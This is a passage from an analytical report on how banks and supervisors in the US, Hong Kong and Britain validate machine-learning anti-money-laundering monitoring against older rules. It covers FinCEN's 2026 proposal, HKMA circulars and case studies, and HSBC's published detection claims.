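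FinCEN stated the duty to act more plainly in its proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). If a bank's testing showed that a new type of customer or activity was high-risk, and the bank went on treating it as low-risk, its programme would not be "reasonably designed". The bank would also have to update its risk assessment "promptly" after a significant change, though FinCEN asked for comments on what "promptly" should mean.

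A bank should therefore decide before a pilot starts who will investigate the extra alerts and how it will pay to fix any gaps the pilot reveals. Otherwise it may find a gap it cannot afford to close, and the 2018 assurances do little to reduce that risk.

### How validation applies to monitoring

The 2018 statement allows banks to test but does not explain how. For that, American examiners have relied on the banking agencies' guidance on model risk, which was written for models of every kind, including those for lending and capital. The part on validation covers checking whether a model performs as expected and finding where it is unreliable. The current version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly in April 2026, describes three components of validation and a general requirement for independent criticism.

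A review of conceptual soundness examines a model's design, including the choice of data, the assumptions and the judgements behind them. For a learned monitoring system, the reviewer should ask whether the training labels came only from the old rules' alerts. The agencies accept that checking the theory behind a model is not always practical. They suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which show how inputs affect its output. Running the model beside the old rules is one such comparison.

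Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. A lender whose model approves 10,000 loans and predicts that 3 per cent will default can count the defaults later. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but it routinely sees its most expensive errors, the approved borrowers who default. In monitoring for money laundering, the most serious errors are the launderers the model misses, and they remain undetected among the customers it passes. Outcomes analysis of the alerts alone therefore measures precision but not recall.

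Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and data change. Suppose a bank introduces instant payments and its alerts fall by a fifth over the next three months. There may be less suspicious activity, or the model may be giving low scores to a type of payment that was not in its training data. Reviewing a large enough random sample of customers without alerts each month could help the bank distinguish between these explanations.

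The agencies define "effective challenge" as criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. U.S. Bank's validation was not independent, because the manager of its monitoring software wrote it himself. The bank's tuning committee also lacked standing, since it wanted lower thresholds but could not get the staff they required.

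A bank normally validates a model before first using it. In urgent cases, the agencies accept that a bank may start using the model earlier, provided it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank replacing a system that its supervisor has found deficient might need this exception, and the obvious control would be to keep the old rules running.

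### What happened to the 2011 and 2021 guidance

The OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote their original model-risk guidance in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 9 April 2021 the three agencies issued a statement on how to apply it to systems for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. Whether such a system counted as a model depended on the bank, but simple tools that flagged transactions on a single factor did not count, nor did systems that only added up cash transactions for the reports banks file on them. The agencies also said that the 2011 guidance was not binding and that banks did not have to duplicate independent tests.

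The three agencies replaced both documents on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists them as rescinded. The new guidance is general, and the agencies issued no new statement on money laundering with it. The table uses the comparison in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

| | 2011 guidance and 2021 statement | 2026 guidance |
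|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Broad, with simple single-factor tools excluded in 2021 | Complex quantitative methods only |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Models bought from a vendor | Get evidence from the vendor, validate independently, plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and analyse its results |
| Size of bank | No threshold, except $1 billion at the FDIC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
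| Departing from the guidance | Not binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

The last row means that an examiner can no longer criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation step. The agencies can still act, but they have to show that poor management of a model led to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

The new definition of a model can cover a learned system but not the rules it replaces. The agencies exclude "deterministic rule-based processes" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a rule that raises an alert at $30,000 of cash in 15 days is probably not a model, but a learned system that scores the same deposits is. A rule with a threshold three standard deviations above average spending could be classified either way. A large bank may therefore validate its new system thoroughly and compare it with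 rules that nobody has validated. Validating both during the parallel run would solve this, and the guidance does not prohibit it.

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, are also outside the guidance. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to apply their general risk controls. Banks have detailed advice on testing a conventional classifier that ranks alerts, but almost none on testing a language model that investigates and closes them. If the language model makes the more consequential decisions, it should have the more detailed guidance. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

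A more basic problem is that the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. When a bank misses a money launderer, it often loses no money unless the authorities find out, and most of the harm falls on other people. The agencies partly correct for this by treating models that help a bank meet legal requirements as generally riskier. Even so, a bank that took the definition literally would put more effort into a loan model than into the system that looks for terrorist financing.

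In its April proposal, published a week before the replacement guidance, FinCEN shared commenters' concern that model-risk principles might be too burdensome and "ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks". The concern is reasonable for outcomes analysis, which assumes that banks can see results they seldom see. Sampling customers who triggered no alerts would fit better, but neither FinCEN nor the banking agencies adopted it to replace what the agencies withdrew.

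### The testing rule that Congress ordered

In section 6209 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress called for a rule on how financial institutions should test the technology they use to comply.

The rule under section 6209 does not appear to exist. FinCEN's *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020* lists the agency's work under the Act, with entries up to February 2026. It includes a technology symposium under section 6211 and a proposed pilot for sharing suspicious activity reports under section 6212, but nothing under section 6209. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), which reviews developments up to October, does not mention a rule or proposal under that section either. FinCEN's 2026 proposal would keep the old requirement for independent testing of a bank's whole programme, but FinCEN sets no method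 for comparing one monitoring system with another.

A testing rule could have set how long a parallel run should last, how many unalerted customers a bank should investigate and when it may switch off the old system. Without one, each bank has to work these out with its own examiner, and two banks with identical results could get different answers. The agencies might have good reasons to hesitate, since a test written for 2021 models could work poorly for 2026 models. But a rule could have specified what to measure without specifying the technology.

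FinCEN also explored no-action letters, in which an agency tells a firm that it does not intend to act against conduct the firm has described. Such a letter could have protected a bank running a particular pilot much more firmly than the 2018 statement does. FinCEN assessed the idea in 2021 and asked for public comments in June 2022, and its list shows no later steps.

### FinCEN's proposal of April 2026

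On 10 April 2026, FinCEN published a proposed overhaul of the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes at banks and ten other types of financial institution. It replaces an unfinished proposal from 2024. Programmes would have to be "effective", which they would be if the institution had established the required parts and implemented them "in all material respects". The required parts are risk-based controls, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer in the United States.

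None of the requirements sets a result to achieve, although FinCEN presents them as a move away from technical compliance and towards results. FinCEN reasonably accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, but it does not say what share a good programme should detect. The invented bank's rules could be part of an "effective" programme whether they caught a quarter of suspicious activity or two-thirds.

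FinCEN encourages institutions to consider technologies such as machine learning and generative AI, but does not require them and acknowledges that they may not suit smaller institutions. Institutions that "responsibly experiment" would face no additional risk of a major supervisory or enforcement action solely because they used innovative technology. This assurance is broader than the one from 2018, which covered only failed pilots. But a bank could still face action if its learned system missed a large amount of laundering.

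Using AI could also count in a bank's favour. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether its innovative work had produced "demonstrable outputs", including through "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools", in the wording that Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* quotes. (Federated learning lets several banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data.)

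This would reward a bank for the cases its learned system gains without counting the cases it loses. The bank could show FinCEN the cases that only the learned system found, because each produced a report, but the cases missed because the rules were switched off would produce no reports. FinCEN asked for comments on how to treat innovative work, so it could still decide to ask for the number of cases lost as well as the number gained.

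Comments on FinCEN's proposal closed on 9 June, but it was not yet law in late 2026. The OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA had issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still advertised advice on preparing before a final rule, and Morrison Foerster's October review lists no final rule. FinCEN proposed that the rule take effect 12 months after it is final, which would be late 2027 at the earliest.

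### Smarter or weaker supervision

The main dispute is about enforcement. Once a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN and the banking agencies could take major action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it, not for isolated, technical or immaterial failures. When using powers delegated by FinCEN, the banking agencies would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a major supervisory action and consider its views. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported in October that people disagreed over whether this would make supervision smarter or weaker.

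Banks have long complained that examiners care too much about paperwork. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* describes supervision that has drifted into "process policing" and second-guessing that have little to do with stopping crime. FinCEN would tell examiners not to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own, and would let banks move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. The U.S. Bank review gives some support for moving staff this way, since the few late reports on high-risk customers and cash services covered more than half of the money.

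The worry about weaker supervision is least convincing where a bank already knows that its monitoring is failing. FinCEN's examples of serious failures include ignoring repeated warnings because resources have become inadequate, and using monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions". U.S. Bank did both. FinCEN also lists backlogs, which USAA had, as a warning sign for banks. The proposal would not affect criminal liability either.

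It is more convincing where nobody has measured the misses. Suppose an examiner investigates 30 randomly chosen customers without alerts and finds one whom the bank should have reported. The bank calls this an isolated error. An exact 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from less than 0.1 per cent to about 17 per cent, so the error could be isolated or part of a very serious failure. The examiner would need a much larger sample to tell, and under the proposal would have more reason to collect one before acting. An examiner without the time may let the matter drop.

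FinCEN's capacity is also a concern, because it would have to review planned actions from several agencies. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* predicts that it would need significantly more staff and expertise. The 30-day period is a smaller problem, because the banking agencies could shorten it to deal with an unsafe practice. The proposal may also have less practical effect than either side expects, because it would leave the essential structure of the requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

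Banks must already arrange independent testing. FinCEN wants testers to use objective criteria and concentrate on whether the programme is effective, but does not require them to investigate customers who triggered no alert. If testers investigated a large enough sample of these customers, examiners would have evidence on whether a failure was isolated or systemic. If they did not, a bank that avoided looking for missed cases would be harder to act against than one that found them and was slow to respond, although FinCEN would hold banks responsible for some problems they "should know" about.

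## Hong Kong's request that banks plan for AI monitoring

On 9 September 2024, the HKMA, Hong Kong's banking supervisor, sent every bank it supervises a circular titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities*. It wrote that AI-powered monitoring had "proved to be more effective and efficient" than conventional rules, and asked banks with large operations in the territory for a board-approved plan for such monitoring. Neither the Dutch nor the American authorities went as far in the cases described above. American regulators allow banks to try learned systems but did not ask them to plan for them. Five months before the circular, the HKMA had published a review of the systems banks already had. Its test of the rules in those systems was more exact than any test it has published of the models meant to improve on them.

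### Rebuilding rules from their specifications

A bank's functional specification states which transactions each rule should count, for which customers, over how many days and above what amount. For its April 2024 review, the HKMA used software to build its own copies of banks' rules from these specifications. It then compared the copies' alerts with those from the banks' live systems. Most of the rules worked as intended, but the HKMA did not publish how many failed or how many banks it tested.

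The American rule raises an alert at $30,000 of cash in 15 days. Suppose the copy of it raises 400 alerts in a month and the live rule raises only 372 of them. The tester looks up the missing 28 and finds that they all include deposits at machines in branch lobbies, which record cash under a different transaction code from the one tellers use. The live rule has never counted those deposits. The HKMA lists problems with transaction codes and wrongly set thresholds among the faults that such a test reveals, and notes that they are hard to spot on a management dashboard. A manager who saw 372 alerts would have assumed it was a normal month. If the live rule had raised an alert that the copy did not, the likely cause would be a change that nobody had added to the specification.

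This test is so effective for rules because the specification determines whether the rule should raise an alert for each payment. The tester can check every payment instead of a sample, and doesn't need to know who is laundering money. Any disagreement means someone has made a mistake.

However, a badly designed rule can pass this test. A filter that flags only cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day would match its copy exactly and still miss people who split their deposits. The test can also overlook missing data if the copy and the live rule read from the same incomplete database. The HKMA checked for missing data separately by tracing data from the banks' source systems to their monitoring systems.

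Only a few of the banks ran this kind of test themselves in their regular reviews. More banks should, because the test costs little compared with investigating customers and its results are much easier to interpret.

### Testing a model that has no such specification

No document determines which customers a learned model should flag. A bank can record the type of model, the training data and the settings, but a second team working from that description might well build a model that gives somewhat different scores. If the two models disagreed about a customer, the tester would not know which was wrong.

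The tester can still do part of the test by taking a stored copy of the approved model, calculating its inputs independently from the source systems, and checking that the live system produces the same scores and applies the right cutoff. This would catch the problem with the lobby machines. It would show that the bank is running the model it approved, but not that the model is any good.

To test whether the model catches laundering, the bank needs cases where the right answer is known. It could insert invented laundering patterns into a copy of its data, such as ten deposits of $2,900, and count how many the model flags. This test comes closest to replacing the specification, because the tester decides in advance what should raise an alert. But it covers only patterns the tester has thought of, and the bank could write rules for most of those. To test for other patterns, the bank needs to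 run the model alongside the old rules, have reviewers judge the alerts without knowing which system raised them, and check a random sample of customers neither system flagged. It also has to repeat much of this work whenever it retrains the model.

The change from rules to models also affects supervision. A supervisor can test a rule using its specification and the data, without relying on the bank's opinion of any customer. To test a model, the supervisor needs analysts' verdicts, which usually come from the bank.

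### The circular of September 2024

The HKMA gave its reasons for preferring AI in an annex titled *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* An AI system can draw on more information than rules usually do, including a customer's history, past alerts, and intelligence from the police and other banks. It can also find new patterns and networks of customers, and combine several alerts on one customer into a single review.

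These are good reasons to expect better detection, but the annex reports only one result, which is that banks with AI systems had turned a higher share of alerts into suspicious transaction reports "without compromising system effectiveness". The HKMA gave no figures. A bank can raise that share by dropping its weakest alerts. If 10,000 alerts lead to 500 reports, the share is 5 per cent. If the bank then raises its thresholds and gets 400 reports from 4,000 alerts, the share doubles to 10 per cent, but the bank files 100 fewer reports. The claim therefore depends on how the banks checked that effectiveness had not suffered, which the HKMA did not explain.

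The HKMA also argued that retraining a model to recognise a new kind of laundering can be much faster than writing and tuning a rule. But two banks in the HKMA's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023), a collection of case studies, kept rules alongside their fraud-monitoring models partly because they could add a new rule quickly when a new scam appeared. A rule needs only a description of the scam, while a supervised model needs examples of it, so the rule probably has the advantage in the first weeks and the model once many variants exist.

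Under the circular, banks with significant operations in Hong Kong were to "give due consideration" to AI, study whether it was feasible given their present and likely future risks, and draw up a plan based on the result. Their boards had to approve the study and the plan and send both to the HKMA by the end of March 2025. The circular did not oblige any bank to adopt AI. Banks have no absolute duty even to automate monitoring, according to *Technology Risks and Rewards from Process Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Hong Kong Institute of Bankers' magazine. A small bank with a simple business may be able to rely on management reports.

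In practice, though, a board that wanted to keep its rules had to defend that choice to a supervisor that had already said AI was better. This is almost the reverse of the bunq case, where the central bank had to prove that an unconventional method was inadequate.

The HKMA could have used the feasibility studies to test its claim by asking each bank to run the two systems in parallel for a few months and count the reports that only one of them led to. The circular contains no such request. The HKMA did plan to discuss the format with banks individually, so it may have asked some of them for figures in private.

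The finews.asia article *HKMA Wants Banks to Upgrade Financial Crime Systems With AI* pointed out that the previous round of upgrades had promised much the same and had seemed to produce only "millions of largely useless alerts". That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, although Hong Kong's banks have since reported their clearest progress on false alarms.

### Sampling the alerts a model closes

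Bank B, in the 2023 collection, is the most detailed of the published cases. Its rules still raise the alerts, and a model trained on the outcomes of past reviews gives each one a risk score. The model also considers whether the customer is politically exposed, opened the account recently or was the subject of an earlier report. If the score is below a set level, the system closes the alert without an analyst.

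Bank B closes 7 per cent of its alerts this way and says that each investigator saves one to three hours a day. Seven per cent of an eight-hour day is about 34 minutes, so most of that saving must come from something else, probably the new case-management tool, which puts the information an investigator needs in one place.

The bank has two safeguards. A closed alert stays dormant for 90 days and reopens if the customer's activity meets preset conditions. Staff also check a sample of closed alerts by hand and use any corrections to retrain the model. Bank B told the HKMA that low reopening rates had given it confidence in the model. Low rates alone don't justify that confidence, because they depend heavily on the conditions. If only another large payment reopens an alert, the alert on a launderer who moves the money once and disappears will never reopen. The sample is better evidence, because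 an analyst looks at the original activity.

The April 2024 review describes a bank, possibly the same one, that tracks the percentage of alerts its model wrongly closes. More banks should publish this figure, but they would have to say what it is a percentage of. For example, a bank might have 10,000 alerts a month, 500 of which would lead to a report if analysts read them all. If its model closed 700 alerts, including 7 that the bank should have reported, the error rate would be 1% of closed alerts, 1.4% of alerts that should have led to a report, or 0.07% of all alerts.

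| The 7 wrongly closed alerts as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 alerts | 0.07% |
| The 700 alerts the model closed | 1% |
| The 500 alerts that should have led to a report | 1.4% |

A supervisor needs the last row, because it shows how much detection the bank has given up and can be compared with a non-inferiority margin. The HKMA does not specify which version the bank uses. The model in this example does better than closing alerts at random, which would have lost about 35 reports for the same 700 closures.

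The bank would know that the number was 7 only if it read all 700 closed alerts. Suppose it reads a random 100 of each month's closed alerts and finds no mistakes. After one month, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 19 of the 700 were reportable, which is nearly 4 per cent of the month's reports. After twelve months without a mistake, the limit is still about 19 for the whole year, or about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 6,000 reportable alerts the bank would have had.

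A small monthly check can therefore provide strong evidence if the bank adds up the results. The combined results are less informative about recent changes, because all 19 mistakes could have happened in December, after the bank retrained the model, so the bank should take a larger sample after every retraining. It should also mix the sampled alerts into the analysts' ordinary queue without marking them, since an analyst who knows the model has closed an alert may agree too readily.

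Even careful sampling checks only alerts that the rules raised, so the customer who stops at $29,000 is not among the 10,000. The model could handle every alert correctly while the rules missed half of the bank's launderers.

Two other banks in the collection were at an earlier stage. At Bank C, 80 per cent of the alerts that the model scored as high-risk led to a report. That is a high rate, since most banks dismiss nearly all their alerts, but the HKMA does not mention what share of all reports came from this group. If the model had scored 100 alerts as high-risk and 80 led to reports, while the other 9,900 alerts led to 420, most reports would still have come from alerts it scored lower. Bank C tests each updated model against the current one on the same data, which helps catch a bad update before it goes live. Bank D trained its model on a year of alerts, tried it for six months, and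 plans to close alerts automatically later.

### Cases in which a model looks for new suspects

The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes four more banks whose models do more than sort alerts. One, a global bank, built a learned system with a cloud provider to monitor more than a billion transactions a month. The bank reported that the system produced 60 per cent fewer false positives and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. The HKMA does not name the bank, but the figures match those HSBC has published for its own system.

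This bank had to show several regulators that detection would be "at least as good as under the previous systems". The HKMA calls the task daunting but does not say what the regulators accepted as proof. The published gain does not show that the bank met this standard, because it leaves out how many cases the new system missed that the old ones had caught.

A regional bank took less risk by keeping its existing monitoring running alongside a new model, which scores each customer from 0 to 1 based on their behaviour and links to other customers. The bank's main aim was to catch more criminals rather than save work. Because the existing monitoring continues, the bank could easily count the cases that only the model found, but the HKMA gives no figures for this bank.

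A large bank used a model to look for shell companies and money mules (people or firms whose accounts criminals use to move money) among its commercial customers. According to the HKMA, the model rated 42 per cent of customers as high risk when the rules had rated them as medium. The bank escalated 70 per cent of these customers for investigation and ended its relationship with 40 per cent over concerns about financial crime. For every 1,000 customers assessed, that would mean 420 with a higher rating, 294 investigated and 168 removed, or 118 if the 40 per cent refers only to those investigated.

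On either reading, the model identified many customers whom the rules had underrated. But the HKMA does not say which group of customers the 42 per cent is a share of, and it is almost certainly not all of the bank's commercial customers. The HKMA also gives no figure for customers whom the rules had rated high and the model rated lower. If the bank now relies on the model's ratings, any cases missed because of the change will be in that group.

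The fourth case, at a digital bank, shows why a fall in alerts is hard to interpret. The bank uses AI to compare the photographs people submit when they open an account. It found the same unknown person in photographs from several fraudulent accounts, and linked more than 200 accounts through similar backgrounds, such as the same furniture. The bank detected 30 per cent more mule accounts, and its transaction monitoring alerts fell by 25 per cent, largely because it had stopped criminals from opening accounts. If the bank had installed a new monitoring system in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the fall to that system, a mistake that running the old and new systems in parallel would avoid.

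### From 48 studies to AI agents

By November 2025, 48 institutions had studied whether AI could improve their monitoring, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup* (2025), which summarises a further circular from the HKMA. The vast majority agreed that AI was useful, but this is weak evidence because the HKMA, their supervisor, had told them so a year earlier.

The HKMA's *Banking Stability*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025, reports that more than 30 per cent of banks with significant operations already used AI in transaction monitoring, and that more than 80 per cent planned to within two years. If these are the same 48 institutions, at least 15 were using AI and at least 39 would be under those plans. Using AI can mean anything from ranking alerts to replacing the rules. HSF Kramer reports that some institutions had stopped relying on rules, while others were adding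 AI one step at a time.

The HKMA's latest interest is AI agents. In a circular of 22 June, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime*, Chan (2026) announced a workshop on them for the following day. He also told banks to keep their plans for AI monitoring under review and report progress when asked. Most banks still use AI to save time, for example by summarising cases or drafting text, and few let agents search for crime. The HKMA would like agents to work as supervised assistants that look for hidden links between accounts and test explanations for what they find.

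Agents would make it harder to compare monitoring systems. If an agent drafts the investigation and a busy analyst signs it, the number of cases judged suspicious depends partly on the agent's judgement. A model trained on those verdicts would learn the agent's mistakes. To compare systems fairly, a bank would need people to investigate some cases without seeing the agent's draft.

The HKMA has also become more careful about claiming that AI has an advantage over rules. In 2024 it presented this as proved. In June 2026 it told boards to expect "clear evidence" that AI was improving detection while reducing unnecessary alerts, and it expected rules to remain as one layer of monitoring. The later position is better because it makes each bank show that its own system works.

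### The missing figures on missed cases

The HKMA has not published a rate of missed cases for any learned system, or an estimate of the suspicious activity among customers who triggered no alert. It came closest in 2023, when it described fraud monitoring at two banks but gave no numbers for either. Bank A tracked its false-negative rate. Bank B ran a learned model alongside its fraud rules and found confirmed frauds that would previously have gone undetected. Banks can count many of the frauds they miss because victims complain.

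Banks probably have some relevant figures on money laundering too. In its 2024 review, the HKMA listed testing above and below the alert thresholds among the methods banks commonly used, but it did not report the results. Its 2025 reviews also covered the use of AI in monitoring, so it may know more than it has published. The published cases are a favourable selection, because one purpose of the 2024 initiative was to share "success stories", and a bank that had tried a model and withdrawn it would be unlikely to be included.

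Hong Kong is unusually well placed to fill the gap because a taskforce of police, banks and the HKMA shares intelligence on accounts linked to crimes under investigation. According to the HKMA, the taskforce helped identify 22,740 new suspicious accounts in 2025. The HKMA could ask each bank how many of its accounts in this group its rules had already flagged, and how many its learned system had flagged or would have flagged. If a bank had 400 such accounts, and the rules had caught 100 and the learned system 180, the detection rates for this group would be 25 and 45 per cent. The bank would also see which of the 100 the learned system had missed.

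Banks' reports help to identify some of these accounts, so in this test each bank should exclude those its own alerts uncovered. The HKMA also encourages banks to feed shared intelligence into their models, so the test should count only accounts listed after the model was trained. The taskforce concentrates on fraud, so the test would be much more informative about scam money than about the proceeds of bribery or tax evasion.

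## HSBC's failed rules and the published results of its learned system

In the second half of 2021, HSBC moved its retail customers in Britain from rule-based monitoring to a learned system that it had developed with Google Cloud. That December, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial supervisors, fined the bank £63,946,800 for failings in its rule-based monitoring. HSBC has since reported that the learned system finds two to four times as much suspicious activity with about 60 per cent fewer alerts. Outsiders know much more about what was wrong with the rules than about how HSBC compared them with the learned system.

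### Eight years of faulty rules

The FCA's findings cover the period from 31 March 2010 to 31 March 2018. HSBC did not dispute them and settled early, which cut its fine of £91,352,600 by 30 per cent. The bank's systems checked around 284.8 million transactions a month, according to Vixio's *Weak Automated AML Procedures Cost HSBC £64m* (2021).

HSBC's retail and commercial business used the same six scenarios, or types of rule, from 2002 to 2016. Its policy required a review every year, but staff did not follow it, as the consultancy Avyse Partners' *HSBC fined* explains. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists patterns that the rules did not adequately flag, including repeated payments in round amounts, several cheques written to disguise one large payment, and changes in a customer's activity over time. The rules also did too little to flag money that arrived from high-risk countries other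 than by wire transfer. HSBC also failed to properly monitor correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another bank's customers, about whom it knows little.

HSBC did not test or update its thresholds before 2016, and it did not test the new ones it introduced afterwards. It had set some so badly that it was "almost impossible for the relevant scenarios to identify potentially suspicious activity", in the FCA's words, quoted in Harrop's *Learning points from the HSBC fine* (2022). It also had too many thresholds to test whether they were appropriate. Until August 2016 it ran rules that suppressed alerts and that it did not understand. In 2011 suppression of this kind stopped all alerts of one type in Wales, and HSBC had to file 1,780 suspicious transaction reports retrospectively, according to The National's *UK slaps HSBC with $85.2m fine for anti-money laundering failures*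 (2021). The bank added scenarios after 2016, but design faults in two of them produced many overdue alerts.

HSBC also failed throughout the period to check that the data entering its systems was complete and accurate, although outside advisers had told it to. It kept no list of its correspondent banking relationships, so it could not tell which payments were missing. Money Laundering Bulletin's *HSBC fined UK£63.9m for catastrophic transaction monitoring failings* quotes the FCA's finding that, as a result, transactions "in the millions in volume and billions of pounds in value" were monitored incorrectly or not at all.

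The FCA gave two examples of customers the bank missed. One was a construction company director involved in a tax fraud, whose account received 16 suspicious deposits in a single day. The other was in prison for smuggling cigarettes while his account showed unusual activity from July 2014 to March 2017, which raised no alert. Detecting these customers doesn't seem to require machine learning. A rule that counted deposits per day could have caught the director, and one that compared an account with its own past might have caught the smuggler. HSBC could therefore have found more suspicious activity just by writing better rules.

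### Where "two to four times" comes from

The claim has changed since HSBC first published it. In its *Annual Financial Report* for 2022, HSBC wrote that the system identified suspicious activity twice as fast and cut the number of cases by 60 per cent, but did not claim that it found more suspicious activity. The earliest version of the "two to four times" claim appears to be in a press release of 21 June 2023, in which Google Cloud (2023) launched AML AI, the product at the core of HSBC's system. Five months later, HSBC's Richard May (2023) reported in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, published on Google's website, that the system identified twice as much financial crime in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking.

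| Source | What increased | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC's annual report for 2022 | Speed of identification, twice as fast | Cases, by 60% |
| Google Cloud, June 2023 | "True positive risk", two to four times | Alerts, by more than 60% |
| May, November 2023 | Suspicious activity, two to four times | Alerts, by 60% |
| HSBC's website | Financial crime found, "two to four times more" | False positives, by 60% |

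The last row, from HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, is the least careful version. According to a footnote in Google Cloud's press release, HSBC counted suspicious transaction reports, not proven crimes.

The switch from alerts to false positives matters less. Google Cloud says about 98 per cent of rule-based alerts never lead to a report. If that were true of HSBC's rules, 10,000 alerts would have led to 200 reports. The new system would instead produce 4,000 alerts and 400 to 800 reports. False alarms would then fall by 63 to 67 per cent, close to the 60 per cent on the website.

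But an alert may not mean the same thing in both systems. Google Cloud's product gives each customer a single risk score, while the older rules raised alerts on transactions. If three suspicious payments by one customer used to raise three alerts and now raise one, the number of alerts falls by two-thirds without any improvement in detection. HSBC has not published how it counted alerts.

Neither company specifies which markets the figures cover, but the launch dates suggest Britain. Katkov (2023), in *HSBC*, a case study for the research firm Celent, reports that the system launched for British retail customers in the second half of 2021, for British commercial customers in the first half of 2022, and in Mexico and Singapore in the second half of 2022. When Google Cloud published the claim in June 2023, only the two British launches could have produced a full year of results. May's split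 between companies and individuals also matches those two launches. "Two to four times" is therefore probably a pair of British results, one for each group, and is weak evidence of how the system performs in other countries.

HSBC has since extended the system beyond Britain. Olivier Franses, who heads the bank's financial crime detection in Asia, told Samtani (2025), in *Shedding Light on HSBC’s Use of Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, that by April 2025 it covered more than 85 per cent of customers there. Where a market is too small to train a model on local data, HSBC uses one trained on a similar market. The British figures are a poor guide to how well these models work in their new markets. Katkov reports consistent detection across the first few countries but gives no numbers.

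### Comparing one year with the next

According to a footnote in May's article, HSBC compared the 12 months after the launch with the 12 months before it, so this was not a parallel run. HSBC adjusted for seasonality, such as a busy December, but not for changes from one year to the next. For British retail customers, the earlier year included months of pandemic lockdown, when people shopped and handled cash differently. If suspicious activity had risen by 25 per cent between the two years for unrelated reasons, a doubling of reports would make the new system only 1.6 times as good as the old one.

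HSBC also left out the first month after the launch, which was sensible because a new system can uncover old cases that had built up under the rules, inflating its first results. Whether one month was enough depends on how quickly investigators worked through those cases.

The extra time investigators have for each alert is a bigger problem for the comparison. With 60 per cent fewer alerts, the same staff have two and a half times as long for each one. May counts this as part of the benefit, writing that investigators could spend more time on suspicious cases and so identified more crime. But the extra time makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model. Suppose the rules raised 10,000 alerts, of which 400 deserved a report, and hurried investigators recognised only 200 of them. If the learned system raised 4,000 alerts containing the same 400 cases, and investigators now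 recognised them all, reports would double even though the system had detected nothing new.

HSBC also changed how it investigates alerts. In the old process, junior staff handled most alerts and passed the riskier ones upwards. Franses describes a new process in which skilled investigators handle every case from beginning to end. He was speaking about Asia, and the change may have come later or not at all in Britain. If British investigators did change their methods at the launch, though, a "case" would not have meant the same thing before and after it.

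The baseline is the year before the British retail launch. That year began in the second half of 2020 at the earliest, more than two years after the period for which the FCA fined the bank. HSBC had introduced new scenarios by then and was carrying out a large repair programme under the FCA's supervision, so it would be unfair to assume that the learned system was compared with the six scenarios of 2002. But HSBC has not published how good its rules had become. As at U.S. Bank, a weak baseline would make a large improvement easier to achieve.

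Despite these doubts, the new system and the people using it probably did produce more reports for less work than the old arrangement. A fourfold increase is too large to attribute easily to a change in customers' habits. HSBC also appears to have filed more reports from fewer alerts, which it could not have done just by lowering its thresholds.

### The cases that only the rules caught

HSBC's figures leave open how many of the rules' cases the learned system would have missed. Suppose the rules would have led to 1,000 reports in a given year and the learned system to 2,000. The bank could truthfully announce that it had doubled its detection in any of these situations:

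| Found by both | Found only by the learned system | Found only by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 700 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is very unlikely, but the middle one is entirely plausible, and its 300 lost cases could be trivial or grave. Even in a parallel run, a ratio of detection rates cannot show how many cases were lost or how serious they were. HSBC's published comparison is even less informative, because its two totals come from different years and have no cases in common to count.

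HSBC could fill this gap with data it already has. Katkov reports that each month the new system takes a few days to analyse 24 months of British transactions, about 8 billion across 63 million accounts. The bank could take every customer it reported in the last year it used the rules, remove those cases from the training data, and count how many the model flags. It would also need to run the old rules on payments made after the launch, to cover newer cases.

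HSBC may well have done something like this in private. According to Katkov, it requires the model to outperform the existing system in operational testing before it goes live in any country. That rule is demanding if "outperform" includes a limit on lost cases, but much weaker if it means more reports from fewer alerts. Katkov does not define the word or give any test results.

### Risks that the model has never seen

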